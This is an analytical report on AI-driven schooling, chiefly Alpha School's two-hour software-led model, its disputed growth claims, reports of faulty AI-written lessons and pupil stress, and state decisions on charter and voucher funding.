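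The trial would have to be larger than the one in Sierra Leone, which had 48 classes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations from either kind of adult, the four groups would need about 70 classes in total. For an effect of 0.1, they would need about 430. Both estimates assume that each class has 25 pupils and that a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes.

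The effect of having tutors approve messages before they are sent would be easier to test, because Eedi can assign each chat to a different arrangement. It could compare sessions in which a tutor approved each LearnLM message with sessions in which the messages went straight to the pupil while a tutor watched and could interrupt. Reliably detecting a difference of 5.5 points on the next topic would take about 1,200 sessions of each kind. The 2025 trial had 328 sessions with LearnLM and 376 with a human tutor alone.

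## Alpha School, where software teaches and adults motivate

A trial that separated coaching from subject teaching would need classrooms where an adult motivates the pupils and software teaches them. Alpha School, a for-profit chain of American private schools, bases its model on this division. MacKenzie Price and the software billionaire Joe Liemandt founded it in Austin, Texas, in 2014.

Alpha School has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026). More than 2,600 pupils at public schools in Texas and South Carolina also use Alpha's software, so most of its users do not attend an Alpha school. Fees run from $45,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses*, though some campuses have charged much less. The Texas Tribune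 (2026) also found a New York high school that charges $150,000 a year and promises a refund if pupils' businesses have not made $1 million by graduation. Alpha has also sought public money through Texas's voucher programme and through charter schools, which nearly every state it asked refused.

### Two hours of lessons in a three-hour morning

Pupils at the Chicago campus start work on their laptops at nine o'clock, according to CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students*. CNN's investigation *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, lists four half-hour sessions in maths, science, social studies and language, plus 20 minutes on skills such as test-taking. Pupils spend afternoons in workshops on subjects like public speaking and personal finance.

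The most detailed account is Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), by an anonymous parent who moved to Austin for a year and sent three children to Alpha's small school for gifted pupils. The parent came to admire the school, but reports that the advertised two hours of learning last until noon or half past twelve, with breaks to run around outside. In Houston, where two public schools are trying the software, the superintendent told the *New York Times* that pupils spent longer on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities.

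The platform sets each pupil 8 to 12 compulsory lessons a day, called "minimums". A typical lesson is a YouTube video followed by problems in an app, which explains each wrong answer immediately. A pupil who gets 80 per cent right has "mastered" the lesson. At the gifted school, a pupil who got 79 per cent could still go on, but she earned no reward and the questions she had missed came back later. The rule at the end of a grade is stricter, because pupils must pass a test on the whole year's material before they start the next grade. A child can therefore be a year ahead in maths and on schedule in reading.

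| Function | Who does most of it at Alpha |
|---|---|
| Choosing the curriculum | Alpha's curriculum team |
| Making the material | Outside app companies, Alpha's staff and generative AI |
| Pacing | Software, though pupils choose the order of the day's lessons |
| Answering questions | Software, then remote coaches |
| Motivating | Guides, with rewards |
| Watching over welfare | Guides and parents |
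| Assessing | Software, plus a national test |
| Certifying | Alpha |

### Practice software and generative AI

Alpha advertises all of its software as AI, but most of what the Astral Codex Ten parent saw was of an older kind. Adaptive practice software chooses the next question according to how a pupil answered earlier ones, and it needs no LLM. The parent found no generative AI in the platform that pupils used in 2024–25. About 80 per cent of the academic work took place in IXL, a commercial practice website that ordinary schools also use. Alpha's own software put the apps behind one login, tracked progress and brought topics back shortly before a pupil was likely to forget them. Dan Goldhaber, an education researcher who saw the maths programme in 2025, also compared it to IXL, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*

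This software still counts as an AI teacher agent, but unlike students using Tsinghua's agents, pupils do not converse with it. On its website, Alpha School calls chatbots "cheatbots" and says that it uses AI for personalised learning plans instead. The rule against chatbots seems looser in the afternoons. Wexler's *The Alpha School Debate* recounts a reading specialist's visit to a Californian campus, where a small boy who was practising reading "his" book aloud explained that AI had written it.

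Former employees say Alpha uses generative AI to write lessons. A lesson written in advance needs checking only once. The third-grade course that one of the Astral Codex Ten children took had 350 lessons: 113 in language, 157 in maths and 80 in science. A subject teacher who spent half an hour on each could check them all in 175 hours, a little over a month of full-time work. The time needed for prior approval is therefore a poor excuse for letting AI lessons with obvious mistakes reach pupils.

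The distinction also affects what should get the credit if pupils do well. Scientific American describes a 2025 review of 28 studies, covering nearly 5,000 school pupils, that found generally positive effects from AI tutoring systems. Their advantage was negligible compared with non-AI computer tutors that made pupils work actively.

### When a pupil is stuck

When a pupil gets a long multiplication problem wrong, the app explains the mistake. If a pattern of mistakes appears, the platform tells the pupil to book a video call with a remote coach. Pupils can also book calls themselves, as the daughter of the Astral Codex Ten parent did more than once a week. She waited five minutes for one call and two days for another. Pupils must also speak to a coach before an end-of-grade test. Alpha therefore does employ people to explain the subject, but they work remotely, and the parent thought most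 of them were in Brazil.

The adult in the room, called a guide, encourages the girl but does not explain the multiplication. Job advertisements quoted by Serfaty and colleagues ask for a bachelor's degree in any field and say a guide "won't grade papers or follow a curriculum". Jennifer Gabler, a former maths teacher with three children at the campus in Brownsville, on the Mexican border, told CNN the school wants "zero teaching" from its staff. Guides often point a stuck child to YouTube or a Google search. Gabler likes the school and the guides but thinks there is still a place for a teacher who understands the material. Alpha told CNN pupils can see qualified human teachers for handwriting, reading difficulties and special needs.

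The rule has some merit, because a child who knows that an adult will explain may stop trying, and a guide who half remembers long multiplication may explain it badly. But a guide who doesn't know the subject will have trouble telling a child who isn't concentrating from one who has been given a question with no right answer, and may tell both to try again. In *The great Alpha debate*, Christodoulou (2026) approves of Alpha's interest in the science of learning and of the talented people it has hired, but doubts that a school can separate encouragement from knowledge of the content, especially with young children and beginners.

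Alpha collects far more information about a stuck pupil than Tsinghua's system does. In *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Carl Hendrick, the chain's chief learning scientist, says the software records whether a pupil paused on a question or guessed her way through five, and combines such data over months. According to the Astral Codex Ten parent, it also tracked pupils' eyes and filmed their faces. Pupils got a report at the end of the day, and parents got a dashboard with marks, minutes spent and links to clips showing what prompted each criticism. When one of the parent's daughters scored 60 per cent in maths one day, she had rushed and ignored explanations, according to the report.

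Guides can follow a pupil's progress and advise her on what to work on, but only Alpha's curriculum team and the companies behind the apps can change a lesson. Feedback does reach the team. For example, the designers changed the programme after the head of the high school noticed that children arriving from Alpha's lower grades were weak in history and geography. That feedback came late, because the weakness only became visible once those children had left the lower school. It is unclear how a guide who spots a bad question can get it withdrawn, or how soon.

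### What "twice as fast" compares

Alpha advertises that its pupils learn twice as fast as others, and has also claimed 2.6 times. The figures come from MAP Growth, a multiple-choice test that gets harder or easier as a pupil answers, and which millions of American children take up to three times a year. As Piper (2026) explains in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, Alpha compares a pupil's gain with the median gain for similar pupils. A third-grader who reads at the 50th percentile might be expected to gain 7 points between autumn and winter. If she gains 14, Alpha calls it "2x growth", but she has not necessarily learned twice as much material.

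The measure becomes unreliable when the expected gain is close to zero. A ninth-grader who reads at the 90th percentile is expected to gain only 0.23 points from autumn to spring, so an increase of two points, well within random variation, counts as almost nine times normal growth. According to Piper, Alpha parent Peter Naimoli alleges that the school averages such multiples across pupils. The table shows this averaging for two pupils, ignoring the different lengths of the two test periods.

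| | Expected gain | Actual gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grader | 7 | 7 | 1.0x |
| Ninth-grader | 0.23 | 2 | 8.7x |
| Average of the two multiples | | | 4.8x |
| Total gain divided by total expected gain | 7.23 | 9 | 1.2x |

If Naimoli is right, a few older pupils can raise the average for the whole school. The problem is worse when there are few pupils, and the gifted school based its claim of fivefold growth on five children.

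In October 2026, the *New York Times* obtained a better figure from Alpha's internal data. Arshad reports that 42 per cent of pupils met the goal of doubling expected growth in both maths and reading. Up to eighth grade, about half of pupils missed the maths goal and a fifth missed the reading goal. Pupils who started behind did worse. Of the roughly one-fifth of Alpha's pupils who had scored at or below the national median in maths, only 37 per cent met the maths goal by winter.

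So Alpha's main advertising claim is false for most of its pupils. That doesn't mean they are doing badly, because pupils at an ordinary school would probably fall short of it more often. If gains among similar pupils had a standard deviation of 7 points (an invented figure), about 16 per cent of third-graders at the median would double their expected gain without any special teaching. So would nearly half of the ninth-graders who need only 0.46 points. By that standard, Alpha's younger pupils are doing well, but a high success rate among the older ones would mean very little. Alpha could settle much of this by publishing each grade's results beside those of similar pupils elsewhere.

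Even real gains on the test may not all be gains in knowledge, because Alpha rewards pupils for their scores. Wexler describes a video in which a graduate recalls that a guide promised to buy her a basket of pink merchandise if she reached the 90th percentile in science. She went from the 50th to the 95th in eight weeks. She says the guide's confidence in her also mattered, and she may have worked hard and learned a lot. But a bored child who guesses in September and concentrates in January will also show rapid growth, and few of the children in the national comparison are offered prizes.

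The test leaves out essays and discussion. The Astral Codex Ten parent thought the school's writing app was poor and saw no advantage over ordinary schools in teaching writing. Wexler quotes Price as saying that pupils get history, social science and writing after they finish their science and language material, so a slow pupil may spend little time on them. Greg Kestin, who led the Harvard trial of an AI tutor, told Scientific American that pupils who learn and take tests under similar conditions can acquire "brittle knowledge" that fails in other conditions.

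### Who gets counted

Comparing pupils with the same starting score removes some of the advantage of enrolling wealthy children, but not the effect of the help those children get at home during the year or of their parents' enthusiasm for the school. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP system, told Scientific American that strong scores may reflect "who's attending the school, not the experience of the kid attending". Justin Reich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told CNN that Alpha should compare itself with other elite private schools.

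Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* describes how its principal gave the results to the chatbots Gemini and Claude and asked how Alpha compared with the most elite schools in the country. But the Astral Codex Ten parent had looked for an elite school that publishes its growth on the test and found none, and chatbots can't make up for that missing data.

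The 42 per cent also excludes pupils who left between the two tests needed for a growth score. If another 15 pupils had left for every 100 who took both tests, and none of the 15 was on course to meet the goal, the figure would be 37 per cent of everyone who started. People outside the company cannot make this correction without knowing how many pupils left and how they were doing. Arshad notes that public schools, unlike Alpha, cannot remove a struggling pupil.

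The results from poorer families and public schools are much less impressive. Alpha reports growth of 2.1 times at Brownsville, a city with about twice the national poverty rate, but half of the campus's pupils were children of SpaceX employees, according to a 2024 promotional video. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that mastery at the campus had risen from 30 to 80 per cent across grades. Jennifer Steele, an education professor who read the company's report for The Texas Tribune, found that increase only among second-graders.

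State tests are harder to select from. The Tribune compared them with what Alpha's leaders had told officials about two charter schools:

| School | What Alpha's leaders said | State test results |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Preparatory School, an existing school in Austin that adopted the software | 50 to 60% were now passing | 21% passed, up from 19%, and the share at grade level fell from 10% to zero |
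| Unbound Academy, Arizona, a new online school | 65% would be proficient in English and 60% in maths after a year | 28% in English and 10% in maths |

Neither school was a fair test of the model. The one in Austin was already failing, and midway through the partnership the state decided to close it. The Arizona results are preliminary, and they can't be used to measure growth without pupils' earlier scores. They do show that the company's forecasts can be far from the outcome.

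An early trial that Alpha did not advertise may offer the most useful comparison. The Astral Codex Ten parent reports that home-schooled children used the same software for about two hours a day, without the guides and the rewards, and progressed at the normal rate. That is a respectable result for two hours' work, but far below the 2.6 times that Alpha claimed for its campuses. The parent saw the same pattern at home. In the months before the move to Austin, getting the children to do IXL lessons was a fight every time. Once they were at the school, they asked for a wireless hotspot in the park so that they could do more of them. Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce* concludes that most of the gains come from motivation rather than the apps. This is plausible, but families who teach at home differ from families who pay $40,000, and the children were not randomly assigned to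 the two groups.

No independent researcher has evaluated the model. Victor Lee of Stanford University told CNN that Alpha refuses to let disinterested researchers study it. The school replied that its outside critics are unfamiliar with its approach, and that it has hired eminent learning scientists to assess its results. Its evaluators are therefore insiders, as at Tsinghua and IISc. Alpha could already run a proper trial by randomly choosing which of the public-school classes that want its software get it.

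### Correcting every classroom at once

Hendrick defends Alpha by comparing it with the teaching most children get now. He told Scientific American that the quality of teaching often varies more within schools than between them, and that people would not tolerate such differences among dentists. A school can't put its best teacher in every classroom, but when it improves a piece of software, every pupil has the better lesson the next day. He compares the process to training a self-driving car over thousands of miles to deal with wobbling cyclists, and expects AI to learn children's misconceptions in a similar way within five or ten years.

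This is a good argument, especially for a child whose own teacher is confused about fractions. The magazine replies that software spreads its mistakes just as easily. Suppose 60 teachers have 25 pupils each, while one program teaches 1,500 pupils, and each teacher and the program has a one-in-60 chance of teaching a certain false rule. On average, 25 pupils learn the rule either way. But the human teachers will usually teach it to a class or two, or to none, while the program will teach it to all 1,500 pupils or to nobody.

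A mistake that reaches everyone is also easier to find, which helps Hendrick's case. If each pupil who meets it has some small, independent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is:

| Chance that a given pupil reports the mistake | One class of 25 | All 1,500 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 14% |

The software also has a record of who took the faulty lesson, so Alpha could send the corrected version to exactly those pupils. If it only updated the lesson, they would still believe the false rule. A teacher who finds out in June that she explained something wrongly in October has no such record to work from.

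These advantages depend on pupils or adults noticing a mistake and on their reports reaching somebody who can act on them. Alpha's staffing makes mistakes less likely to be noticed, because a nine-year-old usually trusts the computer over her own doubts and the guide beside her isn't required to know the subject. The school would gain more of the advantages Hendrick describes if it let somebody in each building, or a coach on call, examine any question that several pupils had failed.

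Hendrick's argument has a further problem if motivation explains most of Alpha's results, because the guides then matter most, and software can't copy them either. The Astral Codex Ten parent counted one adult for every five pupils. At $40,000 a pupil, five pupils bring in $200,000, and a guide's salary of $100,000 is half of that. A charter school with about $10,000 a pupil and one guide for every 20 pupils also gets $200,000 per guide, but each guide has four times as many children to know.

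Kelly Miller, a co-author of the Harvard trial, thinks Alpha's active approach to learning is better than what most schools offer. But she uses AI and recorded lectures for the basics so that she can spend her time with students on harder work. She asked Scientific American what the point would be without that relationship with students.

### Faulty lessons and the staff who found them

In early 2026, 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Alpha's AI was generating faulty lesson plans. According to the company's own documents, these plans sometimes did "more harm than good". The former employees also said that, to train its AI, Alpha had copied material from other online courses without permission. According to WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), the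 reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, also found illogical multiple-choice questions.

A bad question does more harm in a mastery system than in an ordinary class. When a teacher's quiz has a question with two right answers, somebody objects and the class moves on. But Alpha's software may mark one of those answers wrong, treat it as a gap in the child's knowledge and assign her more practice, which counts against her daily target.

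Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, a summary of the 404 Media report, says that Alpha staff raised concerns about whether the lessons were accurate and suitable. The people who could act on those concerns worked for the same company and decided which lessons to release. To Alpha's credit, somebody was checking the lessons and writing down what was wrong. But one former employee complained that "students were being treated like guinea pigs", which suggests that some of the faulty material reached them. According to Privacy International, the school is also accused of using AI to test whether AI-made material was fit for use. Such a check is easy to run and will catch some errors, but a second model may miss a plausible mistake made by the first.

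Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" in the report, but its statement did not discuss any particular lesson. A spokesperson, Anna Davlantes, later told Scientific American that Hendrick's team spends its days "poking holes in everything". Both accounts could be true, because a team that is always looking for faults in AI-written lessons will find a lot of them. Alpha could show that its checks work by publishing how many errors the team catches before and after pupils see the material.

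### Targets and late nights at Brownsville

Alpha opened its Brownsville campus in 2022 and charged $10,000 a year. In the 2023–24 school year, about half a dozen families complained about the teaching model and their children's anxiety, according to documents seen by Serfaty and colleagues. Parents told staff at a 2023 meeting that the daily figures seemed to matter more than learning. Some children stayed up late or spent extra hours on the apps to improve their numbers, and some cried over those numbers.

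Jessica Lopez had hoped that individually paced lessons would suit her older daughter, who is autistic and had always done well at school. Both her girls met their targets on paper, but she felt that they lost their curiosity and became "zombie-like". She withdrew them in 2024 and wrote to Price about the long hours, the dependence on apps and the lack of help from human teachers. She says she found that they had fallen behind when they went to public school.

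The parents noticed this distress and told the school, so it can't be attributed to a lack of information. Price and her colleagues had the power to change the targets. Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that Brownsville at the time used a mixture of school and home-schooling that was "confusing and ineffective", and that it has since transformed the apps, goals and workshops. It also said that the families who left did so because the school no longer suited their preferences.

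Alpha fairly objects to being judged on a few families' experience of an arrangement it has abandoned. Gabler's children, who joined the same campus in 2023, have thrived. Her youngest went "from zero to 100" in reading in four or five weeks and did extra work at home because she was excited. Gabler adds that improvements to the apps have helped to reduce stress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the school had nothing to do with it.

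Some guides, who motivated the pupils but did not write the lessons, told WIRED that pupils worked late into the night to meet the school's goals, and so did some parents, as Arshad recounts. The parent of a 13-year-old who read at an eleventh-grade level said that meeting the goals came with "stress and anxiety". Alpha told The Texas Tribune that it had given WIRED documents contradicting the article's central claims. It would not share them with the Tribune because the strongest evidence included children's mental health records. That is a proper reason not to publish the records, but it leaves readers unable to judge the dispute.

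Five Twelve Thirteen retells another press account of a girl stuck on three-digit multiplication. She spent hours on the lesson outside school and eventually completed it, but by then she had fallen behind the school's goals. Her anxiety grew, and she left. This can happen partly because the mastery rule lets slow pupils spend longer on a topic but the daily quota stays fixed, so they make up the time in the evening. At the gifted school, ten lessons in two hours allowed 12 minutes for each. A child who spends an hour on one lesson has time for five of the other nine and takes four home, which means another 48 minutes of work if each takes 12 minutes.

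A human teacher who saw a child crying over multiplication would probably let the child finish the next day. Alpha could give its guides the same authority, without asking them to teach maths, by letting them reduce a pupil's quota for the day and requiring them to record why.

### Rewards and cameras

The gifted school pays its pupils in "GT bucks", worth ten cents each. According to the Astral Codex Ten parent, a child earned about ten GT bucks for completing the day's minimums and more for extra lessons, up to roughly $2 a day. The parent defends the payments by citing experiments by the economist Roland Fryer, in which paying children $2 for each book they read raised their reading by 40 per cent. They still read more than the comparison group after the payments stopped. Paying for higher test scores had no effect, perhaps because children did not know how to raise them. Wexler is more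 sceptical and cites evidence that the motivation disappears when the reward ends.

Fryer's results support paying pupils for lessons more strongly than they support prizes for test scores, and Alpha uses both. Pupils at the gifted school also earned extra if they finished during school hours instead of at home. The more worrying bonus was a further payment if the whole class did so, which meant that a child stuck on long multiplication cost her classmates money. Friends may respond with kindness and help, but she could also come to dread being last. A guide is well placed to notice which is happening, provided the guide's own success does not depend on the same numbers.

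Some targets have little to do with learning. Riley (2026), in *The future of education isn't here*, reports that a boot camp for older pupils required them to post daily on Twitter and gain 100 followers within eight weeks. Riley, a fierce critic of Alpha, relies partly on anonymous sources, who say the school marked the requirement as complete soon after he wrote about it, even for pupils who had not met it. If so, an outsider's report got the requirement waived when the pupils' own guides had not.

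The cameras can reveal that a silent child is lost, but in the reports that the Astral Codex Ten parent received, they were used to judge effort and attention. A girl who stares past the screen may be lazy, hungry or frightened, and a parent who receives the clip with a complaint about her focus may just tell her to concentrate. Five Twelve Thirteen mentions a report that webcams also monitored pupils outside the school, which would put a camera in the bedroom or kitchen of a child who works late to catch up.

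Recordings made to help a child can also compromise her privacy. Privacy International says that Alpha kept videos of pupils in a Google Drive folder that anyone with the link could open. In its reply to WBUR, Alpha disputed the report's claims about privacy and said that it was committed to "the highest standards of data protection". The children in the videos could not see the problem or fix it, but staff could see it and the company could have fixed it in minutes by changing the folder's settings.

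Two former guides told Serfaty and colleagues that their contracts included non-disclosure agreements, which Alpha says protect proprietary information. One of them described a relaxed place where children worked lying on the floor, more like a start-up than a school. Many families also like the school. Alpha School has published the account of one family whose members "would be crushed to return to regular school". Piper found that plenty of parents knew the growth figures were exaggerated but loved the school anyway, partly because it gave their children ambitious classmates.

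Price argues that a private school is accountable because it must satisfy its customers. She told Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* that public schools have had too little accountability for their academic results, and that Alpha shares pupils' data only with their parents. A family that pays $40,000 and can leave has real power, and Lopez used hers. But each family sees only its own child's dashboard, while the company can see whether fifty children are stuck on the same lesson or working at eleven at night. The Brownsville parents had to form their own text-message group to compare their children's experiences.

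## State decisions on public money for AI-led schools

Parents who pay Alpha's fees can move their children to another school. When a state pays, its officials can also set conditions, and how many they set depends on whether the money funds a charter school or a voucher. A charter school is publicly funded but privately run. It opens only if a public authority approves its application, and the authority can later close it. A school voucher is public money that a family spends at a private school, which needs no charter.

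By March 2026 Alpha's leaders had applied to open charter schools in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed, according to The Texas Tribune. Its reporters, working with ProPublica, verified applications in six states. The schools had different names, but all planned to use Alpha's two-hour model.

| State and proposed school | Date | Outcome | Main reasons or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
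| Utah, Unbound Academy | 8 August 2024 | Not invited to continue | Did not meet the criteria for innovation and risk management |
| North Carolina, 2 Hour Learning Online Academy | 9 September 2024 | Refused unanimously | Unclear role of the teacher, too few hours, statewide scale |
| Arkansas, Unbound Academy | Presented 16 October 2024 | Refused | Concerns included the role of the teacher |
| Arizona, Unbound Academy | 16 December 2024 | Approved, 4 votes to 3 | Lower limits on enrolment |
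| Pennsylvania, Unbound Academy | 29 January 2025 | Refused | Untested model, weak planning, no shown support |
| Texas, Valenta Academy | 27 June 2025 | Vetoed | Little local support, doubts about the model |

### What officials doubted

The minutes of the North Carolina Charter Schools Review Board (2024) give the fullest account of a hearing, on a proposed school that would have taught pupils across the state remotely. MacKenzie Price, Alpha's co-founder, said the day would start with 15 minutes as a group, followed by 25 minutes on each subject and life-skills workshops in the afternoon. A board member asked how this would add up to the required 1,025 hours a year. Price answered that pupils would spend as long in class as pupils elsewhere, but on a different timetable.

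Two hours a day for 180 days is 360 hours, so nearly two-thirds of the required time would have had to come from outside the core lessons. Another member, Alex Quigley, pointed out that parents would have to make sure the second half of the day was effective. Alpha's own campuses have guides for that.

The move online also weakened the applicants' evidence. Price said that Ukrainian refugees, the only pupils using the fully virtual version, were learning 2.9 times as fast as others. But most of the company's results came from private campuses, where one parent had counted an adult for every five pupils. The North Carolina plan mentioned a ratio of 33 to 1, and the board's chair, Bruce Friend, could not tell where that figure came from. A closer comparison may be the home-schooled children who used Alpha's software without guides or rewards and progressed at the normal rate.

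Friend asked who would evaluate pupils' academic work. Price replied that the guide would monitor progress using data the AI tutor gathers. The minutes record no question about who would find or correct a faulty lesson.

Three months later, the North Carolina Charter Schools Review Board approved a statewide remote school managed by the education company Pearson, according to its *2024 CSRB Application Decisions*, so it was not against remote schools in general. That school had applied on the standard timetable to open in 2026, whereas Price's group wanted accelerated approval to open in 2025.

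The Utah proposal was also for a statewide virtual school, with up to 2,000 pupils from its fifth year, according to Unbound Academy's *New Charter School Proposal Application*. The Utah State Charter School Board (2024) stopped the proposal before the full application stage. One official there worried that the instructors might act more like "a life coach" than a teacher, the Tribune reports, and Alpha's leaders admitted that they had not checked the state's curriculum standards before applying.

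Pennsylvania's refusal was the harshest. The state judges online charter schools on five criteria, and its Department of Education wrote in an earlier case that a single deficiency is enough to refuse an application. Unbound's application was deficient on all five, according to Gettysburg Connection's *AI charter proposal invigorates school choice debate*. The department called the model "untested" and found no compelling evidence that pupils would meet academic standards. It also said the applicants had "failed to provide even a list of courses", as quoted in Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025).

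The model was not entirely "untested", since Alpha had run private schools for a decade. But officials in several states asked whether it would work for the children a public school must accept, including those who start behind, have disabilities or are still learning English. Pennsylvania found no adequate plan for disabled pupils. In North Carolina, Price answered that the software teaches each pupil at the right level and that AI does not discriminate. Her husband, Andy Price, answered more usefully that the budget included outside specialists and a full-time special education employee.

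Choosing the right level of difficulty solves only part of the problem. A pupil who can't read the question gains little from an easier one, and software that treats all pupils alike can still fail one who needs something different. At least four applications mentioned programs such as the language app Duolingo for English learners. These may help a newcomer learn English, but she also needs to follow her maths lessons in the meantime.

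The two sides disagreed more sharply about teacher certification. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona approves AI charter school, but education concerns persist*, Ivy Xu of Unbound said its teachers "don't do the actual teaching of academic concepts" because AI does that very well. Aaron Chapin, president of Pennsylvania's largest teachers' union, said two hours of AI-guided learning could not replace direct instruction from a certified teacher. His members' jobs are at stake, and a certificate doesn't guarantee a good lesson, but certification would at least give the school someone trained to question what the software teaches, if that is part of the job.

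### Paying the founders' companies

The Prices planned to sit on the schools' governing boards while the schools paid the couple's companies for services such as the learning platform. At least two state boards objected, according to the Tribune.

The conflict of interest affects teaching as well as money. A governing board should be able to negotiate the price of the software and replace the supplier if its lessons are bad, which is hard when board members own the supplier. At the same North Carolina meeting, Legacy Classical got permission to part with its management company. The school had paid the company a 14 per cent fee and had also paid another firm for services. Its board could decide to leave because it was free to act against the company.

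A school can pay large sums even for cheap software. Price told the North Carolina board that the programme for Ukrainian refugees cost $2,000 a pupil each year. At that rate, a hypothetical charter school with 800 pupils would pay a related company $1.6 million a year. Raising the fee by a quarter would cost the school another $400,000 a year, and the people approving the increase would benefit from it.

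The Prices acknowledged the conflict and promised to correct it. In North Carolina, they said that conflicted members would resign once the school found replacements. Andy Price told Arizona in 2024 that independent Arizonans would form a majority of the Arizona board by the end of that year. Both Prices were still on that board in June 2026, but they could have been in the minority, so their presence does not prove that he broke the promise.

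### Arizona and the case for a trial

The best argument for approving Unbound is that if every state refuses a teaching model because it is untested, nobody can find out whether it works in public schools. Some officials who voted against the company's proposals were sympathetic to it. Friend called the North Carolina plan intriguing, and Quigley found the data compelling.

The applicants also had a serious case against ordinary teaching. In *Virtual Charter School Application for Arkansas* (Price and Eyerman, 2024), they reported that the median pupil in the last year of high school scored 234 in maths, the same as a third-grader at the 99th percentile. A teacher who gives one lesson to a whole class will bore some pupils and leave others behind. That is a good reason to let pupils progress at different speeds, but it doesn't show that software can choose those speeds well without a subject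 teacher.

However, the applicants could have addressed many of the authorities' objections without a trial, by listing their courses, reading Utah's standards, planning for disabled pupils and finding independent board members. If an authority excuses such omissions because a school is innovative, and the school then fails for ordinary reasons, the authority will learn little about the innovation.

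A trial could start smaller than a statewide school. Quigley suggested testing the model inside an existing North Carolina charter school, which would already have buildings and staff, and expanding it if the results were good. Friend agreed. Alpha had a similar arrangement at Texas Preparatory School, but that school was already failing.

Arizona let the company open its own school, for grades 4 to 8. The applicants wanted enrolment limits rising from 250 to 1,000. The Arizona State Board for Charter Schools' *December 2024 Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that Jessica Montierth, who proposed approval, reduced them to 200, 400, 600 and 800. She said the market was "very saturated" and she wanted the school to succeed. The lower limits also meant that fewer children would be affected if the school failed.

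The approved school's preliminary first-year results fell far short of the forecasts in its application. The refusals could not produce this kind of evidence. Because the company made the forecasts itself, it is harder for its leaders to call them an unfair standard.

Unbound Academy is inviting applications for 2026–27 without transcripts or test scores, according to its page *Arizona · Grades 4–8 · Tuition-Free Charter School*. If more families apply than there are places, the school could admit students by lottery and ask researchers to follow both those who get places and those who don't. The two groups would differ only by chance at the start, so comparing their later scores would be a fair test of the school's effect, and the state would not have to fund any extra places.

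### A Texas veto, then Texas vouchers

In Texas, the education commissioner proposes charter schools and the elected State Board of Education can veto them. Commissioner Mike Morath recommended six in 2025, including Valenta Academy in Bastrop. The board, meeting as a committee, voted 11 to 3 against letting Valenta proceed, then 10 to 3 to recommend a veto, according to its *Report of the State Board of Education Committee of the Full Board* (2025). The board confirmed the veto two days later, on 27 June.

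*SBOE Recap* (2025), published by Texas AFT, a teachers' union that opposed the new charters, reports that board members cited the lack of community support and the AI-driven two-hour model. Keven Ellis, a Republican member, told the applicants he was sceptical of the gains they claimed. The board let four of the other five charters proceed, so it was not generally hostile to charter schools.

Alpha's private schools then became eligible for the state's new voucher programme. The Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, runs it and checked whether a school:

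- operates in Texas
- has accreditation from an approved organisation
- has operated for at least two years
- gives annual standardised tests

The schools did not have to follow the state curriculum or show that their model would work. When the Tribune asked about the concerns that had led to the veto, Travis Pillow, the programme's spokesperson, said, "That wasn't relevant." His office had to apply the law as the legislature wrote it.

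The comptroller's office appears to have applied the two-year condition to Alpha as a whole rather than to each campus, which would make the condition looser than it sounds. In the year after the veto, Alpha roughly quadrupled its Texas schools to more than 30 physical and virtual campuses. The programme accepted most of them, so many of those accepted must have been less than two years old.

Tiffany Clark, a Democrat who had voted against Valenta, called this "a backdoor approach". Julie Pickren, a Republican who had voted for it, was delighted and thought the individualised model could help pupils in struggling districts. Both have a point. Private schools usually have more freedom than public ones, and a voucher lets a family leave a bad school and take the money with it. But if the board had good reasons to doubt that the model would teach children, those reasons still applied when the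 money came through parents.

The Tribune reports that the Prices gave more than $2 million to Texas legislators and political committees that helped pass or oversee the programme. MacKenzie Price also gave a total of $300,000 to two politicians who have served as comptroller. The Tribune reports no evidence that the donations influenced the decision to accept Alpha. A short list of yes-or-no conditions gives officials little room to favour a donor, but donors may have influenced which conditions went into the law.

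### What the state can check, and when

| Stage | Charter authority | Texas voucher criteria | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Curriculum, role of teachers, support for disabled pupils | Accreditation | Learning |
| Before opening | Questions about meals and counselling | Accreditation, if it covers them | Welfare |
| Before opening | Budget, expected enrolment, payments to related companies | Two years of operation | Money |
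| During the year | Financial audit, with power to withhold state aid | None | Money |
| During the year | State tests | A standardised test | Learning |
| After poor results | Improvement agreement, refusal to renew, closure | No minimum score | Learning |

Charter authorities can keep checking a school after approving it and before it opens. A school that runs out of money during the year disrupts its pupils' education, even if its software is good. In March 2026 North Carolina's board warned a different school, Ryze Academy, that it had about 140 pupils enrolled and needed 150 to break even, according to the North Carolina Charter Schools Review Board's *NC-CSRB Minutes* (2026). Members said the numbers had to improve significantly before they would vote on letting it open.

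At the meeting where Arizona's board approved Unbound, it also found that an existing school had broken its contract and the law badly enough to justify starting to revoke its charter. The board offered the school an agreement instead, with quarterly meetings over three financial years and a named person responsible for keeping to the rules. The board can also withhold up to 10 per cent of a school's monthly state aid if its audit is late, and it has a standard agreement for schools that receive an F grade.

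Even with these checks, approval does not guarantee quality. Texas AFT says most of the new charter campuses approved since 2016 received a D or an F in the latest state ratings. But the public could see those grades, and the state could act on them, as it did with Texas Preparatory School after low scores and failed audits. The voucher criteria require a private school to give a test but do not require anyone to act on bad results.

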